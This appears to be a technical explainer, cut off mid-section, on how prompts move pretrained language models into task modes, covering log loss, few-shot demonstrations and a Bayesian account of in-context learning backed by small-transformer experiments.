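# How a Prompt Switches a Pretrained Language Model from Web-Text Prediction to a Specific Task

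## What does a base model do, and how can a prompt change it?

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a document and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Software can write with the model by drawing one piece according to those probabilities, appending it and repeating. The text that a user supplies at the start is the prompt. Developers train these models on very large collections of web pages, books and computer code, and for most of the training the only aim is to predict what comes next. With a suitable prompt, however, the trained model will also translate a sentence, sort film reviews into favourable and hostile, or work through an arithmetic problem.

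### Tokens, next-token prediction and log loss

The pieces are called tokens. A token is usually a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. GPT-2, which OpenAI introduced in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that presented GPT-2, write the probability of a whole text as a product with one factor per token:

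$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

Here $s_i$ is the $i$-th token, and each factor is the model's probability for that token given everything before it.

Training needs a score for these probabilities, usually the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A token with probability 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit, a token with probability 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits, and a token that the model was certain of has a loss of 0. Because the probabilities multiply along a text, the losses add. A compression program that used the model's probabilities could store the text in about as many binary digits as the total loss in bits. A model that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary would have a loss of about 15.6 bits per token.

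Different models split text into different tokens, so their losses per token are awkward to compare. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes a family of models with fully public training data, therefore divides the loss on an answer by the number of bytes in it. The largest GPT-2 reached 0.93 bits per byte on enwik8, a benchmark made from Wikipedia, compared with 8 for an uncompressed file.

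Pretraining reduces a network's log loss by adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of numbers its behaviour depends on. After each batch of text, an optimiser changes the weights slightly so that the network would have assigned that text a slightly higher probability. Nothing in this procedure refers to users, questions or helpful answers. What the model learns to predict depends on the pretraining mixture, which is the set of text sources and their proportions. For GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, about 60% of the training examples came from a filtered archive of web pages, 22% from pages selected using links on Reddit, 16% from books and 3% from Wikipedia (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*).

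### Base models and post-trained models

A base model is a model that has only been pretrained. The chatbots most people know are post-trained models, which means their developers trained a base model further to act as an assistant. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes an early case, InstructGPT. People wrote good responses to customers' prompts and ranked the model's outputs. OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the written responses and used reinforcement learning to make highly ranked kinds of output more frequent. This took less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining, so OpenAI described it as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had.

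The boundary between pretraining and post-training has become less clear since GPT-3. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on another 100 billion in a second stage, before what its developers call post-training. About 6% of that second stage is instruction data and about 14% is synthetic question-and-answer text. Together they make up only a third of one percent of everything the model was trained on, but they come near the end, and Ettinger and colleagues put the instruction data there to prepare the model for post-training. A base model from 2025 may therefore have seen many more questions followed directly by answers than GPT-3 had.

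### One question, four prompts

Take the question "What causes the tides?" and a base model with a diet of mostly web text.

Suppose first that the prompt is only the question. On the web, such a line might be the heading of an article, an entry in a list of frequently asked questions, the title of a forum post or an item on a school worksheet, so an answer is only one of several plausible continuations. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that base models tend instead to repeat the question, add further questions or supply more context around it, and that when they do answer, the answer is often incoherent or not very helpful. In a well-known example published by OpenAI, GPT-3 was asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences and produced four more requests of the same sort, about gravity, relativity, the Big Bang and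 evolution. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model was guessing at a pattern, as though the request were text on some random web page. This is a good guess by the standard of log loss, because such requests often appear in lists.

Base models differ widely in how often they continue a question instead of answering it. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 competition mathematics problems and had another model judge whether each response answered the problem or continued the text. Without a template, DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, and a suitable template made the DeepSeek and Llama models answer more often. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models answered every time without a template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba had pretrained them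 on questions joined directly to their answers. If so, the failure to answer a bare question comes from the mix of pretraining data and is not an inevitable result of next-token prediction.

If the prompt instead gives the name of a science forum, the question as a thread title, and then the line "Top answer, 212 votes", the model will probably continue with an explanation, because that is what comes next on pages with this layout. The explanation would likely be a few paragraphs about the Moon's gravity in a chatty forum style, perhaps with a correction of somebody else's mistake. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called GPT-2 "chameleon-like" for taking on the style and content of whatever text came before.

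A header can also lower a model's scores. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, averaged 38.2% on five benchmarks when Liu and colleagues gave it only the problem. Its average fell to 0.0% when they added a header that framed the text as a conversation between a user and an assistant, with special markers around the reasoning and the answer. The effect of a header evidently depends on the model's training, and a layout that looks natural to a human reader may not suit that training.

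The third prompt puts worked examples, or demonstrations, ahead of the question:

```
What makes thunder? → Lightning heats the air so fast that it expands with a bang.
Why is the sea salty? → Rivers carry dissolved minerals into it.
Why do leaves turn yellow? → The green pigment breaks down and the yellow shows.
What causes the tides? →
```

This prompt looks like a list of questions with one-sentence answers, so the most likely continuation is a one-sentence answer. The model will then probably continue the list on a new line with a fifth question of its own. Experimenters therefore cut the output short. In a translation test with a similar layout, Radford and colleagues kept only the first sentence that GPT-2 generated.

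Demonstrations are good at conveying unstated constraints. In the LAMBADA benchmark, the task is to supply the last word of a passage, but nothing tells an ordinary language model that the word must be the last, so it gives some probability to words that would continue the sentence. When Brown and colleagues recast the passages as fill-in-the-blank examples, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% without demonstrations to 86.4% with several. With only one demonstration it fell to 72.5%, perhaps, they suggest, because models need several examples to recognise the pattern. The same format lowered their smallest model's accuracy by almost 20%.

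The fourth prompt is an instruction, which describes the task in words: "Answer the question below in one sentence that a six-year-old could follow", then the question, then "Answer:". Such text appears in exam papers and teaching materials, and the likely continuation is a short, simple sentence about the Moon pulling on the sea. The instruction briefly states the listener's age, which demonstrations could only imply. The closing "Answer:" also matters, because an instruction alone may not produce an answer. The Moon-landing request was an instruction too, and GPT-3 responded with more instructions. An instruction can also leave the format unclear. In an example from Brown and colleagues, someone asked to make a table of world records for the 200-metre dash would still have to guess what the table should contain.

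Adding the header, the demonstrations or the instruction should put most of the probability on one kind of continuation. A task mode is the distribution over continuations that a model produces once the prompt has settled which task is being done. The demonstrations above put the model into a mode of one-sentence answers, and the forum header puts it into one of longer explanations, while the bare question leaves several modes possible. Radford and colleagues write this idea as $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input}, \text{task})$, where the input and the task are both given as ordinary text. One common account treats the prompt as evidence about the task, as in Bayesian inference.

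A prompt does not change a model's weights. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, write the model's answer as $F_\theta(D, Q)$, where $D$ stands for the demonstrations, $Q$ for the question and $\theta$ for the weights. Changing the prompt changes $D$ or $Q$ but not $\theta$, so a fresh prompt without the demonstrations brings the old behaviour back. The term "in-context learning" refers to any improvement on a task that comes from the prompt alone, whether or not the model has acquired anything new.

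### Where a prompt can act inside the network

If the weights stay fixed, two prompts can affect the model differently only through its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it processes a text. GPT-2, GPT-3 and most of their successors are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from a vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Each token has its own stream, which every layer reads from and writes to. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's stream into probabilities for the next token.

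Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, which take information from the residual streams of earlier tokens and add it to the current token's stream. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads in each, and its residual stream is 12,288 numbers wide. The rest of a layer processes each token separately, so a header or demonstration can affect the answer only through attention heads. A transformer with no layers can predict the next token only from the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". It would continue the arrow after "What causes the tides?" the same way whatever header or demonstrations came before the question.

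### How prompting began

Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2 on about 8 million web pages and tested it on standard language tasks without further training. To get a summary of a news article, they added "TL;DR:" to the end, short for "too long; didn't read", which people on the web write before a summary. They let the model generate 100 tokens and kept the first three sentences. On ROUGE, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, the results averaged 21.40, compared with 15.03 without the hint. The hint clearly changed the model's output, but the summaries scored only slightly above three sentences picked at random from the article (20.98) and well below the article's first three sentences (31.55).

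GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (another word for weights), more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Brown and colleagues tested it systematically with an instruction and no demonstrations (zero-shot), with one demonstration (one-shot), and with as many as would fit into its window of 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). On three sets of factual questions, which the model had to answer from memory, the percentage of correct answers rose at each step:

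| Benchmark | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |

The demonstrations were other questions with their answers, so they could hardly have supplied the missing facts. Brown and colleagues suggest that the WebQuestions questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike GPT-3's training text, and that the demonstrations let the model adjust. They leave open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one from its training.

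Newer base models can do worse with demonstrations than without them. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 23.8% with four demonstrations and 38.2% when given only the problem.

To explain the switch, we need to know why training on next-token prediction produces a network that a line or two of text can move from one task mode to another, and which activations carry the change. We also need to know how much information the switch requires, which we can measure in bits, as with log loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that when the prompt contains only the question about the tides, the model gives the mode of one-sentence answers a probability of 1/32. Singling out that mode then takes 5 bits, yet the demonstrations that produced the switch above were dozens of tokens long.

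## Why does next-token training teach a model to infer the task?

Suppose "Mr." is always followed by "Dursley" in half of the documents in a training set, and always by "Wonka" in the other half. Without using the text before "Mr.", a network could do no better than give each surname a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit every time. If it used that text, it would still lose 1 bit at the first surname in a document, but almost nothing at later ones. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, trained small transformers on data of this kind, with filler words between the names. The trained networks' predictions were uncertain at the first name and confident at later ones.

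The training data didn't label which book each document came from, but working that out makes the next token easier to predict. The Bayesian account of prompting extends this idea to all of a model's training text. In this account, each document comes from one of many sources, and a prompt is evidence about which one.

### From log loss to a posterior over tasks

Let $\tau$ stand for a source, and let $P(\tau)$, its prior, be the share of training documents that come from it. One source might be recipe sites, and another might be lists of questions with one-sentence answers. A task is then a source whose documents happen to carry out that task. The probability that a randomly chosen document begins with the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is

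$$\xi(x_{1:n}) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau)\, P(x_{1:n} \mid \tau)$$

After the first $n-1$ tokens, Bayes' rule gives the posterior, which is the probability of each source in light of the text so far:

$$P(\tau \mid x_{<n}) = \frac{P(\tau)\, P(x_{<n} \mid \tau)}{\xi(x_{<n})}$$

Dividing $\xi(x_{1:n})$ by $\xi(x_{<n})$ gives the probability of the next token:

$$\xi(x_n \mid x_{<n}) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid x_{<n})\, P(x_n \mid x_{<n}, \tau)$$

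This is an average of the predictions each source would make, weighted by the posterior. A prompt takes the place of $x_{<n}$. When the prompt puts nearly all the posterior weight on one source, the average is almost identical to that source's prediction, and the model is in the corresponding task mode.

To see why training should lead to this predictor, take any model $q$ and compare its average log loss with that of the mixture, on text that comes from the mixture:

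$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}[-\log q(x_{1:n})] - \mathbb{E}_{\xi}[-\log \xi(x_{1:n})] = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\!\left[\log \frac{\xi(x_{1:n})}{q(x_{1:n})}\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi \,\|\, q) \ge 0$$

The last quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the text with $q$ instead of $\xi$. It cannot be negative, because $\ln t \le t - 1$ for every positive $t$, so the average of $\ln(q/\xi)$ is at most the average of $q/\xi - 1$, which is at most zero. The divergence is zero only if $q$ and $\xi$ agree on every text that the sources can produce. So no model has a lower average log loss than the Bayesian mixture, and any model that matches its loss makes the same predictions.

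*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) presents this derivation and the corresponding training procedure. The procedure picks a task at random, generates a sequence from it, and adjusts the network's weights to lower the log loss on that sequence, without ever giving the network the task's name. It then starts again with an empty context.

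The result concerns only the network's outputs, so a network could match the mixture without storing a list of sources or computing a posterior as a separate step. Theorists can also divide the same documents into sources in many ways, so what counts as one task is partly their choice. The derivation identifies the best possible predictor but doesn't show that training finds it. Genewein and colleagues give several reasons why it might not, including too little data, too small a network, poor optimisation and prompts unlike the training text. They expect models to come closer to the best predictor as the models improve.

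A model's predictions on one task depend on all the other tasks in the training mixture. Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of coin flips, each produced by one coin from a bag of coins with different biases, and then tested them on a fair coin. As the models saw more flips, their loss first rose, because a head or two makes a coin biased towards heads more probable, and then fell as heads and tails evened out. The measured loss curves followed those the researchers had calculated from the mixture.

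### Ten bits against a task

Bayes' rule is simplest to apply using odds. New text multiplies the odds on a task by the ratio of the text's probability under that task to its probability under the rest of the mixture. Base-2 logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so evidence adds up in bits, as log loss does.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a task has a prior probability of 1/1024, so the odds against it are 1023 to 1, or about 10 bits. Suppose also that each demonstration is about 5.7 times as probable under this task as under the other sources, which adds 2.5 bits of evidence. That is roughly the ratio if the demonstrated output has a probability of 70% under the task and 12.5% under the other sources. After $n$ demonstrations, the log odds in favor of the task are about $-10 + 2.5n$ bits.

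| Demonstrations | Log odds (bits) | Posterior probability of the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0.1% |
| 2 | −5 | 3% |
| 3 | −2.5 | 15% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 85% |
| 6 | 5 | 97% |
| 8 | 10 | 99.9% |

Each demonstration raises the log odds by the same amount, but the probability barely moves at first and then climbs from 15% to 85% between the third demonstration and the fifth. An abrupt change in behaviour is therefore compatible with a steady accumulation of evidence. An instruction also adds to the log odds. If "Translate into French:" is a thousand times as common before French translations as elsewhere, it adds about 10 bits, as much as four of these demonstrations.

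Real demonstrations would differ in how much evidence they supply. As rivals that predict the demonstrations poorly lose weight, the remaining rivals are those that predict them better, so later demonstrations tend to add less evidence. A misleading demonstration can lower the odds of the correct task. But if the demonstrations come from that task, their average evidence against any one rival is the KL divergence between the task and that rival, which is never negative.

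### Prompts do not look like documents

The derivation assumes that the prompt begins an ordinary document, but a list of demonstrations often does not. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave the first detailed treatment of this problem. In one of their examples, the prompt has three lines, "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", and GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. The relevant source is short biographies, which typically give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. In a biography, "German" might come before "physicist" but hardly ever before "Mahatma Gandhi". The prompt is therefore improbable under every source, including the right one. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, note that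 the steps from an answer to the separator and from the separator to the next input hardly occur in pretraining data, unlike the step from input to answer.

Xie and colleagues model each source as a hidden Markov model, which moves at random through a series of hidden states and emits a token from each. A "concept" $\theta$ sets the probabilities of moving between states. To produce a document, one draws a concept from the prior and runs the corresponding model. A prompt contains several independent examples of $k$ tokens each, all from the same concept $\theta^*$, with a separator such as a line break between them.

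Each example supplies evidence for $\theta^*$ in its own tokens, while the unnatural joins can supply evidence against it. The theorem requires the first to outweigh the second for every rival concept $\theta$:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) > \epsilon^{\theta}_{\text{start}} + \epsilon^{\theta}_{\text{delim}}$$

The left side is the average evidence against $\theta$ from the $k$ tokens of an example. The terms on the right bound how much the separator and the start of a new example can offset this evidence. If the condition holds, the ideal predictor's most probable answer becomes the right one as the number of examples grows without limit.

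In the invented example above, if each join subtracted 1 bit of evidence, each demonstration would contribute 1.5 bits, and it would take seven demonstrations instead of four to pass even odds. If each join subtracted more than 2.5 bits, every demonstration would make the odds worse. Longer examples help because they contain more familiar text for each join, including the input tokens. A list of names followed by nationalities is therefore evidence for the biography source partly because it contains names. Some rivals are too similar to $\theta^*$ to satisfy the condition, but they also tend to give similar answers. For these cases, Xie and colleagues prove, under further assumptions, that the excess error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/k$.

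The theorem assumes a model that matches the pretraining distribution exactly, a prompt whose concept is part of the mixture, and a separator that does not strongly favour a rival concept. It covers only the most probable answer, so it does not show that the model's probabilities are right.

To test the idea on trained networks, Xie and colleagues built GINC, a small synthetic dataset with five concepts and 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens in all. They trained transformers and LSTMs (an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time) and gave them prompts with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples. Extra examples did not help when all the documents came from one concept, or when the documents contained every possible transition between tokens but no consistent concepts. The networks evidently needed training documents that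 differed from one another but were each internally consistent.

Some of the GINC results fit this explanation less well. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples of length 10, a 16-layer transformer answered 84.7% of the prompts correctly, while an LSTM with a slightly higher pretraining loss answered 95.8%. Average log loss is a poor guide to accuracy on these prompts, probably because the joins between prompt examples hardly occur in training text, so a network can predict such text badly with little effect on its average loss. Reordering the same four examples changed a transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40%. In some settings, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, and recovered only when there were more. Xie and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar layout interferes with prediction at first, and they compare this with GPT-3's accuracy on LAMBADA, which is lower with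 one example than with none.

Natural text may be closer to a prompt than a hidden Markov model suggests. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024) traces in-context learning to passages that repeat the same form. A table of capitals or a page of exercises already contains transitions from one example to the next like those in a few-shot prompt.

### How close trained networks come to the ideal

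*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026) extends the theory to mixtures with two levels. For each training prompt, a type of task is drawn first, such as linear or nonlinear regression, and then a particular function of that type. The model sees inputs with noisy outputs and predicts the next output. The paper uses squared error instead of log loss, so the ideal prediction is the average over the posterior.

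They split the total error into two parts. The first, the "Bayes gap", is the distance between the model and the ideal predictor, and it falls with more and longer training prompts. The second is the uncertainty that remains even for the ideal predictor, and only more examples in the prompt can reduce it. Their bound on this second part has one term for the difficulty of the true type of task and another for not knowing which type it is:

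$$5B^2\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\, e^{-Dk/2} + (T-1)\, e^{-Ck}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of examples, $T$ is the number of types, and $\alpha$ is the prior probability of the true type. $D$ is a lower limit on the average evidence per example against any wrong type, $C$ also depends on how much that evidence varies, and $B$ limits the size of the outputs. The fraction $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ is the prior odds against the true type, which would be 1023 for the task in the table. Both exponentials shrink by a constant factor with each example, as the odds in the table did. The number of examples needed to keep the term small grows only logarithmically with $T$, as long as the types remain equally easy to tell apart.

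In their experiments, a transformer with GPT-2's architecture trained on two types of regression made predictions close to those of the ideal predictor for the mixture. After about three examples, it was often nearly as accurate as a Bayesian predictor that was given the type in advance. With three types and noisier outputs, it needed more examples to identify the type. The bound on the Bayes gap covers only a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention, and the analysis assumes a fixed, finite number of types, but neither condition holds for a language model trained on the web.

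In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained transformers on sequences from random sources whose probabilities changed with every sequence. They measured, in bits, how far the transformers were from the ideal, a Bayesian predictor that was given the family of sources and the prior but not the particular source. In one experiment, each sequence came from one of three families, chosen at random. After four tokens, four-layer transformers from two training runs were within 0.0052 and 0.0025 bits of the Bayesian predictor.

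The transformers had also learned the prior. Feder and Urbanke trained one network on coins that came up heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and another on coins with any bias. They tested both on 20% and 80% coins. Over 256 flips, the network with the narrower prior saved 2.293 bits compared with the other. The saving was 2.290 bits for two exact Bayesian predictors.

Other structure was harder to learn. In one family, each symbol stood for a pair of independent variables, and the assignment of pairs to symbols changed with every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, the log loss of two-layer transformers was about 0.14 bits per token higher than that of a predictor given the exact source. This was no better than a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs (0.124 bits). Eight-layer transformers with four times as much training reduced the gap to 0.040 bits, close to the full Bayesian predictor's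 0.038. Minimising log loss therefore leads towards the ideal predictor, but the network needs enough layers and training to get there.

Feder and Urbanke also tested whether the transformers fail in the same ways as the Bayesian predictor. They took networks trained on pairs with a fixed assignment and scrambled the symbols. A Bayesian predictor with the old assignment can't fully recover, however long the sequence, because none of its sources fits. In the harder of two versions, its excess loss was still 2.299 bits per token after 1,024 tokens, and the transformer's was 2.309. There would be no reason to expect such a close match if the network had only learned a good general-purpose method of prediction.

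### Do language models update like Bayesians?

These networks were all small, and the people who trained them had designed the sources. Nobody can list the sources of web text or their prior probabilities, so nobody can calculate what the ideal predictor would do. Mao and colleagues complained in their survey that the evidence for the account was either synthetic or purely theoretical. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) cautions that the result of Xie and colleagues is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language. It adds that a network can make the same predictions as a Bayesian even if its training was nothing like Bayesian updating of its weights.

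Tests on real language models therefore look for properties that any Bayesian predictor should have. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, chose the martingale property. Suppose a model has seen 50 flips of a coin and predicts the 51st. Now let it write flips 51 to 99 itself and then predict the 100th, and average that prediction over many repetitions. The average should equal the original prediction, because the invented flips contain no new information about the coin. In symbols, for every $k \ge 1$,

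$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid z_{1:n})$$

where $Z_i$ is the $i$-th flip. The property must hold for any Bayesian who regards the order of the flips as irrelevant.

Falck and colleagues tested the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, and the post-trained models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After 50 real coin flips, continuations of 25 flips mostly passed, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Continuations of 100 flips failed more often. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 deviated in further tests. Both post-trained models also failed on short descriptions of patients with a symptom and a disease. Falck and colleagues concluded that their results falsified the hypothesis.

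Falck and colleagues did falsify the claim that these models learn in an exactly Bayesian way. But they also write that a general-purpose model "can at best approximate" Bayesian learning, and that small errors accumulate over a long continuation. If a model had a 1% chance of making an error at each flip, 22% of 25-flip continuations and 63% of 100-flip continuations would contain at least one error. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral-7B came closest to Bayesian behaviour on coins. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3. If so, the objection would be weaker for base models.

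The test also assumes that a Bayesian predictor should treat a list of zeros and ones as flips of a single coin. A Bayesian predictor of web text would assign some probability to other sources, such as lists with a repeating pattern or a gradual trend, so its predictions could drift. Order also affects the predictions of Xie and colleagues' ideal predictor, because the examples in a prompt are not independent under a hidden Markov model. However, when the prior is unknown, one could defend almost any drift as Bayesian by assuming a suitable source.

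A more useful reply is to measure how much the deviations increase log loss, as Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) do in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They accept that models change their predictions when the order of the examples changes, which rules out exact Bayesian prediction for data whose order is irrelevant. After 256 coin flips, the log losses of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, mostly in post-trained versions, were 0.020 and 0.011 bits per prediction higher than that of a Bayesian reference. By that point, counting heads gives almost the same prediction as Bayes' rule, so these figures don't show which of the two the models are closer to. The two methods are easier to distinguish on short sequences. With four possible symbols and only four observations, the 7B model's predictions, averaged over orderings, were 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian ones than to the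 raw frequencies.

According to Chlon and colleagues, much of the sensitivity to order comes from how transformers encode position. In the Qwen2.5-7B base model, restarting the position numbers at each demonstration reduced the variance between orderings about 21-fold, though it slightly raised the loss. The models did less well on regression, where Qwen2.5-7B was still 0.131 bits from the Bayesian reference after 100 examples.

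Whether the drift appears early or late depends on the test. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) considered the coin and bell-curve tasks too artificial, so in *From Drift to Coherence* they had a post-trained Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row. Its average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled, whereas the coin predictions had gone wrong mainly in long continuations. A stable average is necessary for the martingale property but does not prove it.

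The most direct evidence for base models comes from *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), which covers five families of models with no post-training. It measures how closely changes in the models' probabilities for various propositions follow Bayes' theorem when the prompt supplies evidence. Larger and more capable models followed it more closely. This trend is expected if better prediction brings a model closer to the Bayesian mixture, but it does not show how far the best models remain from that mixture.

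## Which training mixtures produce task inference?

The ideal predictor from the previous section can only use the sources in its training mixture, even when a prompt comes from a different source. Trained networks sometimes do better and infer a rule that appeared nowhere in their training data. To find out when this happens, researchers train small transformers on artificial mixtures, where they control the number of tasks, how much the tasks differ and how much text each one supplies.

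### Recognising a task or estimating a rule

Suppose each training document lists the colours of balls drawn with replacement from one urn, and the urns differ in their share of red balls. A memorising predictor stores the share for each urn in the training data and uses the draws to calculate which urn the document came from. A generalising predictor estimates the share from the draws, without storing any urns.

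Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, define both as Bayesian predictors that differ only in their priors. The memorising predictor $M$ divides its prior among the $K$ tasks in the training data, so it is the weighted average from the previous section. The prior of the generalising predictor $G$ covers the whole range of tasks from which the experimenters drew those $K$, which turns the sum into an integral:

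$$G(x_n \mid x_{<n}) = \int P(\tau \mid x_{<n})\, P(x_n \mid x_{<n}, \tau)\, d\tau$$

When balls come in $V$ colours and every mix of colours is equally likely in advance, the integral can be computed by counting. A colour that has appeared $c$ times in $t$ draws has probability $(c+1)/(t+V)$ on the next draw.

In this invented example, the balls come in two colours and the training set has only two urns, one 30% red and the other 90% red. The table gives each predictor's probability that the next ball is red.

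| Draws so far | Memorising | Generalising |
|---|---|---|
| Known urn (30% red), 3 red in 10 | 30% | 33% |
| New urn (60% red), 6 red in 10 | 44% | 58% |
| New urn (60% red), 60 red in 100 | 30% | 60% |

The memorising predictor is already right after ten draws from the known urn, but it gets worse with more draws from the new urn. Sixty reds in a hundred draws are improbable for both stored urns but far more improbable for the 90% one, so the predictor becomes almost certain that the draws come from the 30% urn.

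Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, calculate how much context each method needs. In their model, a document consists of tokens drawn at random from one of $K$ topics, and each topic is a fixed set of probabilities for $V$ possible tokens. The memorising predictor needs context that grows only with $\log K$, much as in the bound of Wakayama and Suzuki. The generalising predictor must estimate $V-1$ probabilities, and its excess loss after $t$ tokens is still about $(V-1)/(2t)$ nats (a nat is 1.44 bits).

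The memorising predictor is optimal for the training tasks, so a network that generalises does not reach the optimum for its own training data. The experiments are meant to explain why.

### First results, 2022 and 2023

In 2022 Chan and colleagues reported that whether in-context learning emerges depends on statistical properties of the training data. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025), Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues credit Chan's group with showing the importance of anisotropic data, which vary more in some directions than in others.

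Raventós and colleagues (2023) varied the number of tasks instead. Each task was a linear regression defined by a set of hidden weights. A prompt lists inputs with their weighted sums, and the model must predict the sum for a new input. As Cagnetta and Christensen recount, transformers trained on few tasks could only memorise them, and a general ability appeared above a threshold number of tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues report in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) that this threshold rose with the number of weights. Raventós and colleagues called the ability non-Bayesian because the Bayesian optimum for a finite set of training tasks is to memorise them. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that it is Bayesian under the broader prior of $G$, so the dispute is partly about which prior to assume.

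Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained a 12-layer transformer on two families of function. In half of the training prompts, the output was a weighted sum of 20 input numbers. In the other half, only two of the 20 weights were nonzero, which makes the function much easier to identify for a learner that knows about the restriction. After 16 examples, too few to determine 20 weights, the transformer was about as accurate on each family as a model trained on that family alone, so having to infer the family from the prompt barely reduced its accuracy.

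The same experiments showed little sign that models could generalize beyond their training mixture. A model trained only on the two-weight functions did badly on the 20-weight ones, and vice versa. Another model, trained on both straight lines and cosine waves of a single variable, could continue either, but its predictions for a weighted sum of the two were erratic unless one dominated. The training waves had an average frequency of 1, and only about 1 in 10 million had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. Predictions remained good at fairly rare frequencies but got worse as the frequencies became more extreme. Yadlowsky and colleagues concluded that in-context learning may depend more on what the pretraining mixture covers than on a general ability to extrapolate.

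### Four phases in transformers trained on Markov chains

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) gives the most complete account of what such networks learn. The tasks are Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Each chain has 10 states and its own randomly generated table of transition probabilities. The researchers fixed $K$ chains before training, with $K$ between 8 and 1,024 in the main runs, and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences of length 256. They then tested the networks on new sequences from the training chains and on sequences from unseen chains.

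At almost every stage of training, the networks' predictions were close to those of one of four Bayesian predictors. Gibson and colleagues call the corresponding regimes phases, by analogy with phases of matter.

| Phase | How the network predicts the next state |
|---|---|
| G1 | From how often each state occurs in the context |
| G2 | From how often each state has followed the current state in the context |
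| M1 | It uses how often each state occurs to recognise a training chain, then applies that chain's stored transition probabilities |
| M2 | It recognises the chain from pairs of neighbouring states, then applies the stored probabilities |

All the networks entered G1 soon after training began. When $K$ was below a first threshold of about 94 chains, a network then moved to M1 and gradually to M2, and it failed on new chains. Above that threshold, it switched abruptly to G2 and predicted new chains about as well as training chains. For intermediate values of $K$, this ability was temporary, and the network drifted from G2 to M2 with further training. Gibson and colleagues estimate a second threshold at about 7,000 chains, beyond which a network should stay in G2 however long it trains. They extrapolated this figure from the time networks took to start memorising, which increased with $K$.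 A second extrapolation, from the share of chains that the networks memorised, gave about 5,000.

The phases also differ inside the network. Gibson and colleagues looked for the parts that matter in each phase by replacing the signal on one connection at a time with an average and measuring how much the prediction changed.

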